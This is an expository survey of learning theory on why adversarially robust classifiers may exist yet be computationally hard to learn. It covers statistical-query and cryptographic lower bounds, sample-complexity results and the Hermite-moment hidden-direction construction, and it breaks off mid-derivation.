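# Robust classifiers that exist but are computationally hard to learn

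## What it means for a robust classifier to exist, to be computable and to be learnable

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Work on such attacks began with spam filters and malware detectors in the early 2000s and grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could change the answers of the best image-recognition networks of the time. Defences have not kept up with these attacks. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reports that the strongest defence then known correctly classified fewer than half of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, under very small changes, while undefended networks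 exceeded 95% on unchanged images. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) still describes robustness for large-scale systems as "far from reach".

One possible explanation is that robust classifiers are computationally hard to learn. A classifier with the desired robustness may exist, and a modest number of examples may be enough to identify it, yet every efficient learning algorithm may fail to find it. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in time polynomial in the dimension or length of the input.

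### Ordinary error and robust error

Let X be a random input and f(X) its true class. The ordinary error of a classifier h is

P[h(X) ≠ f(X)].

For the robust error, an adversary may first move the input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in some norm such as Euclidean distance:

P[there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X)].

Some papers compare the answer with f(X + z), the true class of the changed input. The two versions agree whenever no change within the budget alters the true class. For bit-string inputs, ε is usually the maximum number of flipped bits.

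A small example in the plane shows how much ordinary error and robust error can differ. Class 0 consists of points (0, y) with y uniform between −2 and −1, and class 1 of points (0.1, y) with y uniform between 1 and 2. The first coordinate is a label coordinate, meaning that it determines the class, but a change of 0.1 can turn one class's value into the other's. The classifier h₁ answers 1 when the first coordinate exceeds 0.05, and h₂ answers 1 when the second coordinate is positive. Both have ordinary error 0. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can make h₁ misclassify every point by moving it 0.1 sideways, so h₁ has robust error 1. Changing h₂'s answer takes a move of at least 1, so its robust error is still 0. At a budget of 1.5, the robust error of h₂ rises to 1/2, because the adversary can change its answer on the half of the points with |y| below 1.5. No other rule does appreciably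 better at that budget, because balls of radius 1.5 around points of opposite classes overlap, and any answer in the overlap is wrong for one of the two points.

The ordinary error does not favour h₂ over h₁, but h₂ is easy to find in this example. Bubeck and colleagues introduced the label coordinate in a construction that replaces the second coordinate with a signal that a broad class of algorithms cannot detect efficiently.

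To keep robust error low, a learner also has to control both ordinary error and boundary volume. Lange and colleagues define a classifier's boundary volume as the probability that some point within distance ε of X gets a different answer from X, and they note that robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. At a budget of ε = 0.2, h₁ has ordinary error 0 but boundary volume 1, while a classifier that always answers 0 has boundary volume 0 but ordinary error 1/2.

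### Classification tasks

Bubeck and colleagues define a classification task as a family of pairs of distributions (D₀, D₁), with one distribution for each class. The learning algorithm can be designed for the family, but it isn't told which pair the data come from. It receives n independent samples from D₀ and n from D₁, and must output a classifier. The definition uses a family because an algorithm for a single known pair could have a robust classifier built in and ignore the data.

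A classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust for a pair if, for each class i,

P[there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and f(X + z) ≠ i] ≤ δ, where X comes from Dᵢ.

So δ is the maximum robust error allowed within each class. The task is robustly learnable with n samples if there is an algorithm that, for every pair in the family, outputs a classifier meeting this bound with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is arbitrary, since using log(1/η) times as many samples reduces the failure probability to any desired η.

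With ε = 0, this is essentially the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, states the convention that an algorithm that runs in time t may only output a classifier that a computer can evaluate in time t. Without this rule, a learner could postpone all the hard computation until classification.

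### Four questions and five situations

For a given task and budget, these four questions can have different answers. Does a robust classifier exist? Can a computer evaluate one efficiently, computing f(x) from x in polynomial time? Are a small number of samples enough to determine one, given unlimited computing time? Can an efficient algorithm find one from those samples? *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) sorts the answers into five "worlds".

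| World | Exists | Efficient to evaluate | Few samples suffice | Efficient to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | no | – | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes, though perhaps nobody knows the algorithm yet |

Four of the five worlds come from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) added World 2 a few months later in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, after noticing that someone could have a complete description of a robust classifier and still be unable to run it in reasonable time.

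The case for World 1 is based on a model by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, in which a smooth function turns a random Gaussian vector of length about √d into an image. Every classifier in this model is vulnerable to changes of constant size in that vector. Real images probably do not behave this way, because people seem to classify them robustly with few errors.

For World 3, Schmidt and colleagues show that a single sample is enough to tell apart two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions with low ordinary error, while doing so robustly takes on the order of √d samples. That gap is modest, and under mild conditions the number of samples needed never grows faster than the dimension. A more recent result covers any class of functions with finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC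 Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that robust learning of such a class needs, in the worst case over distributions, only a constant factor more samples than ordinary learning. But their method calls, as a black box, a procedure that minimises robust error on the training data, and the theorem does not bound that procedure's running time. A shortage of data therefore looks like a weak general explanation, and the question of running time stays open.

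Worlds 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart by experience, because in both people may try one algorithm after another and fail. Showing that a task belongs to World 4 requires a proof that no efficient algorithm exists.

### What "hard to learn" means

Degwekar and colleagues set a demanding standard for such a proof. There must be one efficient procedure P that changes inputs within the budget, such that every classifier that an efficient learner outputs is right about P(x) with probability at most

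½ + negl(n).

Here negl(n) is a negligible function, one that eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, so the learned classifiers do essentially no better than coin flips. This standard requires more than a failure of robustness. The adversary must find its changes efficiently, since misclassified points that nobody can locate pose little threat, and the same P must defeat every learner. In the planar example, P would set the first coordinate to 0.

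Nobody can yet prove this kind of hardness against all efficient algorithms without relying on an unproven assumption. When an efficient robust classifier exists, such a proof would also settle the central open question of complexity theory by showing that P differs from NP. Theorists have therefore either proved hardness only for restricted classes of algorithms or made an unproven assumption.

### Restricting the algorithm: statistical queries

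In the statistical-query (SQ) model of Michael Kearns, the learner never gets individual examples. It submits a function q with values between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns two numbers u and v with

|u − E₀[q(X)]| ≤ τ and |v − E₁[q(X)]| ≤ τ,

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over D₀ and D₁. The number τ is the tolerance. Any answers within the tolerance are allowed, including the least helpful ones. An SQ algorithm counts as efficient, in the definition that Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives, if the number of queries, the value of 1/τ and the time to evaluate each query all stay polynomial.

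Suppose a query q(x) on the planar task is 1 if the second coordinate exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The true averages of q are 0 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1. With τ = 0.1, the oracle might return 0.08 and 0.43. These differ by 0.35, which is more than 2τ, so the learner can be certain the classes differ in the second coordinate. With data, the learner can replace the oracle by averaging q over samples. The number of samples needed grows like 1/τ², so a couple of hundred per class are enough here. A tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million samples, and a tolerance of 2⁻ᵈ requires about 4ᵈ, which is too many to collect when d is large.

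Hardness can be proved in this model without any assumptions. The classic example is parity, where the inputs are random strings of n bits and the label is whether the number of ones in a secret subset of positions is odd or even. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any single bounded query with all these parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the parities can correlate with it by more than τ. For the rest, the oracle can give the answer it would give if the labels were coin flips. Each query therefore eliminates only about 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ candidates. A theorem in Reyzin's survey shows that at least (2ⁿτ² − 1)/2 queries are needed. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is over 6 × 10²³ queries.

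An SQ bound rules out a large group of algorithms, but not every efficient one. For parity, a learner given individual noise-free examples can treat them as linear equations and recover the subset by Gaussian elimination in polynomial time.

SQ bounds mostly cover gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient of a loss by averaging a quantity calculated separately for each example. Each coordinate of that average, clipped to a fixed range, is the answer to a statistical query. In practice, the average is taken over a random batch and rounded, so the answers are approximate, as the SQ model assumes.

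How closely statistical queries (SQ) model gradient descent depends on the batch size and the rounding of gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that if gradients are rounded to the nearest 0.001, training with batches well above a million times log n can learn only what statistical queries can. With the same rounding and batches below 125, gradient descent on a specially built network can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, including Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal link "tenuous" because an SQ oracle's errors can be adversarial, while those from random batches are not. An SQ bound is therefore good evidence, but not proof, of what gradient descent on ordinary networks cannot learn.

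### Assuming that some problem is hard: cryptography

A cryptographic reduction covers every efficient algorithm, at the price of an assumption. Two families of distributions Xₙ and Yₙ are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A,

|P[A(x) = 1] − P[A(y) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

with x drawn from Xₙ and y from Yₙ. The distributions themselves may be very different. A generator that stretches n random bits into 2n bits can reach at most one in 2ⁿ of the longer strings, yet its output may pass for random with every efficient test.

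The connection to classification is short. Suppose the adversary's procedure P turns the two classes into indistinguishable distributions, even for algorithms that also receive the training samples. If the two classes are equally likely, a learned classifier R is right with probability

½ P[R = 0 | class 0] + ½ P[R = 1 | class 1] = ½ + ½ (P[R = 1 | class 1] − P[R = 1 | class 0]),

and the last bracket is negligible, because otherwise R itself would be a test that tells the distributions apart. This is the pattern of a reduction: an efficient robust learner would break the cryptography, so if the cryptography holds, there is no such learner. A robust classifier can still exist, since the two distributions may lie far apart and a person with the right secret key may be able to separate them quickly.

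The weakest assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist. A function g is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but every polynomial-time algorithm A fails to invert it on random inputs:

P[g(A(g(x))) = g(x)] ≤ negl(n).

Multiplying two large random primes is a familiar candidate for a one-way function, and inverting it means factoring the product. Degwekar and colleagues describe one-way functions as a way to generate hard problems along with their solutions. Given a one-way function g, someone picks x, publishes g(x) as the problem, and keeps x as the solution. Most of cryptography requires at least that one-way functions exist.

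The more famous assumption, that P differs from NP, is usually not enough to prove that learning is hard. It implies only that certain problems have some hard instances, whereas a learner faces examples drawn from a distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) narrows this gap by using NP-hardness to derive lower bounds for learners limited in both samples and running time.

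### Where the obstacle might lie

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue for World 4, in which the obstacle is finding the robust classifier. They say adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of the computational limits of learning algorithms. A rival view is that a robust classifier has to be more complex than a non-robust one, and in extreme cases is too complex to evaluate. Degwekar and colleagues constructed hard tasks of both kinds but are optimistic about natural tasks. They would be surprised if image classification provided what is needed to build public-key encryption, so they suggest that the right algorithm just hasn't been discovered yet. Lange and colleagues have since found such an algorithm for one well-behaved setting, in which the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the learner is measured against the best classifier among those with few inputs near their boundary.

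## Why few examples suffice when a robust classifier exists

Suppose a learner has a finite list F of candidate classifiers, and at least one of them is robust for whichever pair of distributions the data come from. For each candidate, the learner can count how many training examples can be changed within the budget ε so that the candidate misclassifies them. It then outputs the candidate with the lowest count. This rule is called robust empirical risk minimization, or robust ERM, where "empirical risk" means error on the sample.

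If some candidate has no robust error, it never fails on the sample. A bad candidate, with robust error above 0.01 in at least one class, has a probability below 0.99ⁿ of classifying n examples of that class without a failure. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the probability that any bad one does so is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1/3 at about n = 69,100. So 69,100 examples per class are enough to pick, with probability at least 2/3, a classifier with robust error of at most 0.01 in each class from a list of roughly 10³⁰¹. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number only about doubles the sample.

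Bubeck and colleagues prove the general version, in which even the best candidate may have some robust error δ. If F contains an (ε, δ)-robust classifier for every pair in the task, then robust ERM outputs an (ε, δ + δ′)-robust one with probability at least 2/3, from a number of examples per class on the order of

n = (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log|F|.

For the proof, let p(f) be the robust error of f in whichever class is worse for it, and let p̂(f) be the same quantity measured on the sample. A Chernoff bound limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes strays from its expected value. Applied to all candidates at once, it gives, up to a constant,

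|p(f) − p̂(f)| ≤ √(p(f) · log|F| / n).

With n equal to 4 times the expression above, the right-hand side is at most (δ′/2) · √(p(f)/(δ + δ′)). The robust candidate has p ≤ δ, so its score on the sample is at most δ + δ′/2. The winner f̂ scores no worse, and therefore

p(f̂) − (δ′/2) · √(p(f̂)/(δ + δ′)) ≤ δ + δ′/2.

The two sides are equal when p(f̂) = δ + δ′. Beyond that point the left side keeps growing, so p(f̂) cannot exceed δ + δ′.

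With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.01, the formula gives 4 × 100 × 693, or about 280,000 examples per class, ignoring the other constants. But a computer that tested 10¹⁸ candidates per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to try them all.

### Continuous families and generative models

Most tasks involve a continuum of possible distributions, so no finite list can include them all. The standard remedy is to choose finitely many representatives so that every pair of distributions in the task is close to one of them. The smallest number of representatives that works is the covering number, which replaces |F| in the bound.

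One way to measure closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two distributions are within δ′ of each other, a classifier's robust error differs between them by at most δ′, and the final guarantee weakens to δ + 2δ′. But total variation is a strict measure, because shifting every image in a collection by an imperceptible amount can put the new distribution at the maximum distance of 1 from the old one.

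If every point moves by at most ε′, a classifier that was robust at budget ε is still robust at budget ε − ε′, because a change of at most ε − ε′ to a moved point is a change of at most ε to the original. Bubeck and colleagues therefore let a representative differ from its neighbours by allowing a small fraction of the probability to move any distance and the rest to move by up to ε′. This reduces the learner's robustness budget by ε′.

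They apply the idea to data from a neural generative model, a network that turns random Gaussian noise into, say, images. Suppose that each class lies within ε′, in this point-moving sense, of the output of some network with m weights between −B and B, ℓ layers and at most d units per layer. Then the logarithm of the covering number is at most on the order of

mℓ · log(dB/δ′),

at the cost of ε′ + δ′ of the budget. The proof rounds every weight to a fine grid. A small change in the weights can grow by a factor of about dB at each layer, so the grid spacing has to be around (δ′/dB) raised to a multiple of ℓ. Taking the logarithm of the number of grid values for each weight produces the factor ℓ · log(dB/δ′), and there are 2m weights in the two networks together.

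"Few" here means polynomially many, which can still be a lot. For a generator with a million weights and ten layers, with δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.01, the bound is more than a billion examples per class if the unstated constant is near 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in total. Since this is only an upper bound, the true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem does not show that existing datasets are large enough.

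### A Gaussian example that needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argue that a shortage of data is at least part of the problem. In their main example, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1, while σ is a constant times d^(1/4). The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4.

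Anyone who knew θ could classify robustly by the sign of θ·x. For class +1, this score averages d, its noise is only of order d^(3/4), and the adversary can lower it by at most εd.

With a single example (x₁, y₁), a learner can use w = y₁x₁ in place of θ. When the constant in σ is small enough, this gives ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability. But the coordinates of w are mostly noise of size about d^(1/4). An adversary who pushes each coordinate of the input by ε against the sign of w lowers the score by about εd^(5/4), which for large d is far more than d. Averaging n examples divides both the noise and this drop in score by about √n, so the drop falls below d when n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

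Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples suffice for 1% robust error, unless ε is so small that one example is enough. They also prove that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing time, can reach this error with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples. Below that number, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the 1/2 achieved by always giving the same answer. To prove the lower bound, they draw θ at random. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z whose largest coordinate is about √(2n · log d)/σ. If that is below ε, the adversary can subtract z from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The two classes then have the same distribution, given the examples the learner has seen.

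This does not contradict the log|F| bound. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the hard family is essentially a set of 2ᵈ distributions, so their theorem gives a robust classifier from order d examples, which is more than the order √d needed here. In a million dimensions with ε = 1/4, ordinary learning takes one example, robust learning takes about 60, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, and the general theorem guarantees success with about a million. Learning is computationally easy in this case because the learner only has to take an average.

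*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) explains the gap between robust and ordinary learning in Gaussian models. Robust learning needs as many examples as ordinary learning would need if the adversary had first moved the two class means as close together as its budget allows. Let r be the remaining distance between the means, in standard deviations. With n examples in d dimensions, an efficient estimator comes within order e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n of the best possible robust error, and no estimator can do substantially better. Since r · e^(−r²/8) never exceeds about 1.2, order d/α examples bring the excess error below α for any r.

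The direction of the means affects how much the adversary can increase the error. Suppose both means have length 6, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If the means are spread evenly over all coordinates, the adversary can cancel them, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. If they lie entirely in one coordinate, the best robust error approaches one in a billion as d grows. The ordinary error is about one in a billion in both cases.

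A better choice of classifier can also close the gap. Schmidt and colleagues give a second example in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and then one example is enough. A similar thresholding step reduced the data that networks needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that a sample requirement proportional to the dimension can also become independent of it once the margin between the classes exceeds the budget by a fixed amount.

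Some experimental evidence suggests that data are in short supply. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10. It fitted its training images fully even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove that in the Gaussian model the additional examples need no labels, because a classifier trained on the few labelled examples can label the rest well enough. They then added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the training method they built on. The same network scored 89.7% on unchanged images, so training on eleven times as many images closed only part of the gap between accuracy on attacked and unchanged images.

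### Guarantees for every distribution

The log|F| bound requires a list or a cover suited to the task's distributions. PAC theory instead allows any distribution and compares the learner with the best function in a class H. The VC dimension v measures how rich H is. In ordinary learning, picking the function in H with the fewest training errors is enough. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that the robust version of this rule can fail at every sample size, even when v = 1.

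The construction starts from 3k points with non-overlapping balls around them. For every choice of k of these points, H contains a function that answers −1 at one spot, a flaw, inside each of the k balls and +1 everywhere else. No two functions share a flaw, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. If the data is uniform over 2k of the points, all of class +1, then the function whose flaws lie in the other k balls is perfectly robust. But after k examples, a learner that has to choose from H knows at most k balls to avoid, and any function it chooses has k flaws. If the 2k points were picked at random, on average at least half of these flaws land in the balls around them, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. Combining such classes for every k gives a single class for which no sample size is enough for such a learner.

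The finite bound still holds in this example, because the number of functions grows exponentially with k, so its logarithm grows with k. The learner could also succeed easily by outputting the function that always answers +1, which is perfectly robust but does not belong to H. A learner that may output functions outside H is called "improper", and Montasser and colleagues show that an improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in v.

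Two papers in 2026 independently removed the exponential: Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and the paper by Hanneke and Shaeiri. Let α be the robust error allowed beyond that of the best member of H, and η the allowed probability of failure. In the realizable setting, where the data allow some member of H a robust error of 0, the required number of examples is

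n = O((v + log(1/η))/α).

In the agnostic setting, which drops that assumption, it is

n = O((v + log(1/η))/α²).

Both papers prove the realizable bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the agnostic bound in this form, while Montasser's version has an extra factor of log² n. The bounds hold for every distribution and every rule about which changes the adversary may make. Only their constants could improve, because an adversary with budget 0 can change nothing, which makes the problem ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds are known.

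Both methods use bagging, which means training on many random subsamples and taking a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2 and run robust ERM on every resulting subsample. Suppose the vote trained without example i fails at some point zᵢ near it. Then at least half of the subsamples that omit i produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Every subsample that contains i produces a classifier that is right at zᵢ, because robust ERM fits its training examples robustly in the realizable setting. So a classifier that is wrong at r such points must come from a subsample that omits all r corresponding examples, and only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of subsamples do. The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of errors can occur. Together, these facts imply that at most 60v of the examples can fail in this way, however large the sample is.

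These bounds are consistent with the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst-case guarantee is of order d training examples for both ordinary and robust learning. Both need fewer in the Gaussian example, and ordinary learning needs far fewer than robust learning.

### Running time

These guarantees bound the number of examples but ignore the computation needed to find a good candidate. According to Montasser, bagging gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting if there is an efficient algorithm for robust ERM. Even evaluating one candidate can take a lot of computation, because the learner has to check whether any point in the ball around each training example changes the answer. A fast procedure for robust ERM might not be enough either. Montasser constructs classes of VC dimension v for which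 any learner that accesses the class only through such a procedure must call it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, regardless of how many examples it has. At v = 20, that is about two million calls. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, a number of calls polynomial in v is enough.

A problem can be easy to solve even when the list of candidates is huge. In noise-free parity, Gaussian elimination quickly finds the right subset among 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Showing that a particular task is hard therefore requires a proof that no shortcut like this exists. Bubeck and colleagues look for such a proof for a family of distributions with secret directions, where the log|F| bound guarantees that order d examples determine a robust classifier.

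## A task with hidden directions that statistical queries cannot find

The idea of hiding information in a secret direction comes from *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2016), by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. They start with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, pick a random unit vector v, and replace the bell curve along v with some other one-dimensional distribution A. The data stay Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Anyone who knows v can compute v·x for each data point x and see that the values do not follow a bell curve. Otherwise, they have to search for v among exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Statisticians call this search problem non-Gaussian component analysis.

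Bubeck and colleagues turned the search into a classification task. Class 0 follows a distribution A along the secret directions and class 1 follows a distribution B, while both classes follow the same Gaussian in all other directions. A and B must be far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but their averages must be so close to a Gaussian's that statistical queries cannot find the secret directions.

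### Two distributions with the same moments

The i-th moment of a one-dimensional distribution is the average of xⁱ. A learner searching for v would naturally start with moments. If A had a variance other than 1, the learner could estimate the covariance of every pair of coordinates, about d²/2 numbers, and find v as the direction whose variance isn't 1. If A first differs from the Gaussian at moment m + 1, the learner can instead estimate the averages of products of m + 1 coordinates. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), this finds v with roughly d^(m+1) samples and time. That is polynomial in d for any fixed m, so a proof of hardness needs an m that grows with d.

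Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method of numerical integration, gives suitable distributions. It replaces an average over a Gaussian with a weighted average over k points, and it is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2k − 1. The points are the roots of the k-th Hermite polynomial Heₖ, and a root x has weight k!/(k² · Heₖ₋₁(x)²).

The smallest useful case uses k = 2 and k = 3. He₂(x) = x² − 1 has roots ±1, each with weight 1/2. He₃(x) = x³ − 3x has roots 0 and ±√3, with weights 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

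| Moment | Gaussian | ±1 | 0, ±√3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 9 |

Both distributions match the first three Gaussian moments, so any cubic polynomial has the same average under both. But their closest points, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart, so a single value identifies the distribution it came from.

To prove the general fact, we divide a polynomial p of degree at most 2k − 1 by Heₖ, which gives p = q · Heₖ + r with q and r of degree below k. The Gaussian average of q · Heₖ is 0 because Heₖ is orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. Its average over the k points is also 0 because Heₖ vanishes at each of them. Only r remains, and the weights make its two averages agree.

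For larger m, Bubeck and colleagues use the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, the m-th for A and the (m + 1)-th for B. Both distributions match at least the first m Gaussian moments. The two sets of roots interlace, and any root of one polynomial is at least order 1/√m from any root of the other, because the (m + 1)-th polynomial has its peaks and troughs exactly at the roots of the m-th. Near its roots, the (m + 1)-th polynomial oscillates like a wave with a frequency of at most order √m, so getting from zero to a peak or trough takes a distance of at least order 1/√m.

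Distributions on isolated points are too far from a Gaussian for the proof to work, since the ratio of their density to the Gaussian's is infinite at those points. Bubeck and colleagues therefore smooth them. They replace a value X by

√(1 − 1/m²) · X + (1/m) · Z,

where Z is an independent standard Gaussian. The added noise has variance 1/m². The matched moments survive, because the same operation turns a Gaussian into a Gaussian and the i-th moment of the result depends only on the first i moments of X.

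The noise has standard deviation 1/m, while the gaps have size about 1/√m, so for large m the noise rarely moves a value past the midpoint of a gap. At m = 2 the noise is still too large, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against a gap of 0.73. At m = 100 the smallest gap is about 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of 0.01, and the noise moves a value past the midpoint of that gap less than once in a million draws. In general, this probability is at most e^(−Ω(m)), where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m.

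### A vote over k secret directions

With a single secret direction, an adversary can change the class by moving an input about 1/√m along it. The budget that a robust classifier can tolerate would then shrink as m grows, and m has to grow to make the task hard. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by using k secret directions u₁, …, uₖ at right angles to one another. A class-0 input has an independent value from A along each of them and a class-1 input has an independent value from B. With u₁, …, u_d as a full set of perpendicular directions, the density of class 0 is

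A(u₁·x) ⋯ A(uₖ·x) · G(uₖ₊₁·x) ⋯ G(u_d·x),

where G is the Gaussian bell curve. Class 1 has B in place of A.

A robust classifier can take a vote. For each secret direction, it checks whether uᵢ·x is closer to one of A's points or to one of B's, and it outputs the class that wins the most directions. Nearly always, at least 90% of the directions vote correctly. An adversary then has to flip 40% of all k votes to change the outcome, and each flip takes a move of order 1/√m. Since the directions are perpendicular, the squares of these moves add up, so the whole change has a length of at least order

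√(0.4k · 1/m), which is of order √(k/m).

Bubeck and colleagues prove that there are two sets, one for each class, that lie at a distance of Ω(√(k/m)) from each other and each contain all but a fraction e^(−Ω(km)) of their class.

For m = k = 100, a value lies within 0.025 of its original point about 99% of the time. Flipping such a vote requires moving the value by at least 0.025, so flipping 40 votes requires a change of at least 0.16, compared with 0.025 for a single direction.

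This classifier is quick to run because it only computes k inner products and counts votes. The family contains one pair of distributions for each of 2^(d^Θ(1)) possible secret subspaces, where Θ(1) denotes a positive constant. The logarithm of that number is at most of order d, so by the log|F| bound, order d examples are enough to determine the classifier, and the only remaining difficulty is finding the subspace.

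### Making ordinary learning easy

If the search for the hidden directions is hard, then learning any classifier for the task as described so far is also hard, robust or not. The task would then be a poor model of image recognition, where networks classify unchanged images very well and fail only under attack. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add the label coordinate, an extra number in front of each input that is 0 for class 0 and ρ for class 1, where ρ is a small positive constant. This makes ordinary learning easy, because a linear classifier that compares this number with ρ/2 makes no errors on unchanged inputs, and standard methods such as logistic regression find a linear classifier in polynomial time.

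An adversary with a budget above ρ can set the label coordinate to 0 on every input. If a learner outputs a classifier f that is robust at such a budget, then the rule that maps x to f(0, x) classifies the original inputs, which have no label coordinate, with equally low error. The learner's statistical queries also translate to the original task, because a query q(t, x) on the extended task is equivalent to q(0, x) on class 0 and q(ρ, x) on class 1. An efficient robust learner for the extended task would therefore give an efficient ordinary learner for the original one. The robust classifier still exists, since the vote ignores the label coordinate. This argument does not establish whether natural data contain anything like such a coordinate.

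The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues combines these properties. For all sufficiently small ρ, γ > 0, there is a family of 2^(d^O(1)) pairs of distributions (D̃₀, D̃₁) over ℝᵈ such that:

- Almost all the mass of D̃₀ and D̃₁ lies in a Euclidean ball of radius O(√d).
- Each pair has an (Ω(√(1/γ)), 2^(−d^Ω(γ)))-robust classifier, and O(d) samples suffice to learn an (Ω(√(1/γ)), 0.01)-robust one.
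- Each pair has a linear, non-robust classifier, which an algorithm can learn in polynomial time.
- For every ε > ρ, learning an (ε, 0.01)-robust classifier takes at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) statistical queries with accuracy as good as 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

The parameter γ controls the number of matched moments, m = d^Θ(γ). A smaller γ allows a more robust classifier but weakens the lower bound, which then covers only less accurate queries. Even so, for any fixed γ, answering one query at the limit of the bound's accuracy range requires 1/τ² samples, which is exponential in a power of d and far more than can be collected in practice.

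The same result holds when the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε, as is usual in experiments on images. To show this, Bubeck and colleagues multiply each input by a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of entries ±1 whose rows are perpendicular. If no coordinate of the transformed input changes by more than ε, the original input moves by at most ε in Euclidean distance, so the vote stays robust. Changing the label coordinate by ρ changes each transformed coordinate by only ρ. The largest coordinates of the transformed data are of order √(d log d).

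### Why a hidden direction leaves almost no trace

The lower bound rests on how much two versions of the task, with different secret directions, have in common. Let G now be the standard Gaussian density in d dimensions. The pairwise correlation of two densities P and Q relative to G is

χ(P, Q) = ∫ P(x)Q(x)/G(x) dx − 1 = E[(P(x)/G(x) − 1) · (Q(x)/G(x) − 1)], with x drawn from G.

Each bracket is the relative amount by which a density exceeds the Gaussian at x. The correlation is large if P and Q exceed the Gaussian in the same places, and near 0 if their deviations are unrelated. When P = Q, the correlation is the chi-squared divergence χ²(P, G), which measures how far P is from the Gaussian.

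With one secret direction, the correlation has an exact formula. Let hᵢ = Heᵢ/√(i!) be the normalised Hermite polynomials. In one dimension, the ratio of A to the Gaussian bell curve can be written as

1 + a₁h₁(s) + a₂h₂(s) + …, where aᵢ is the average of hᵢ under A.

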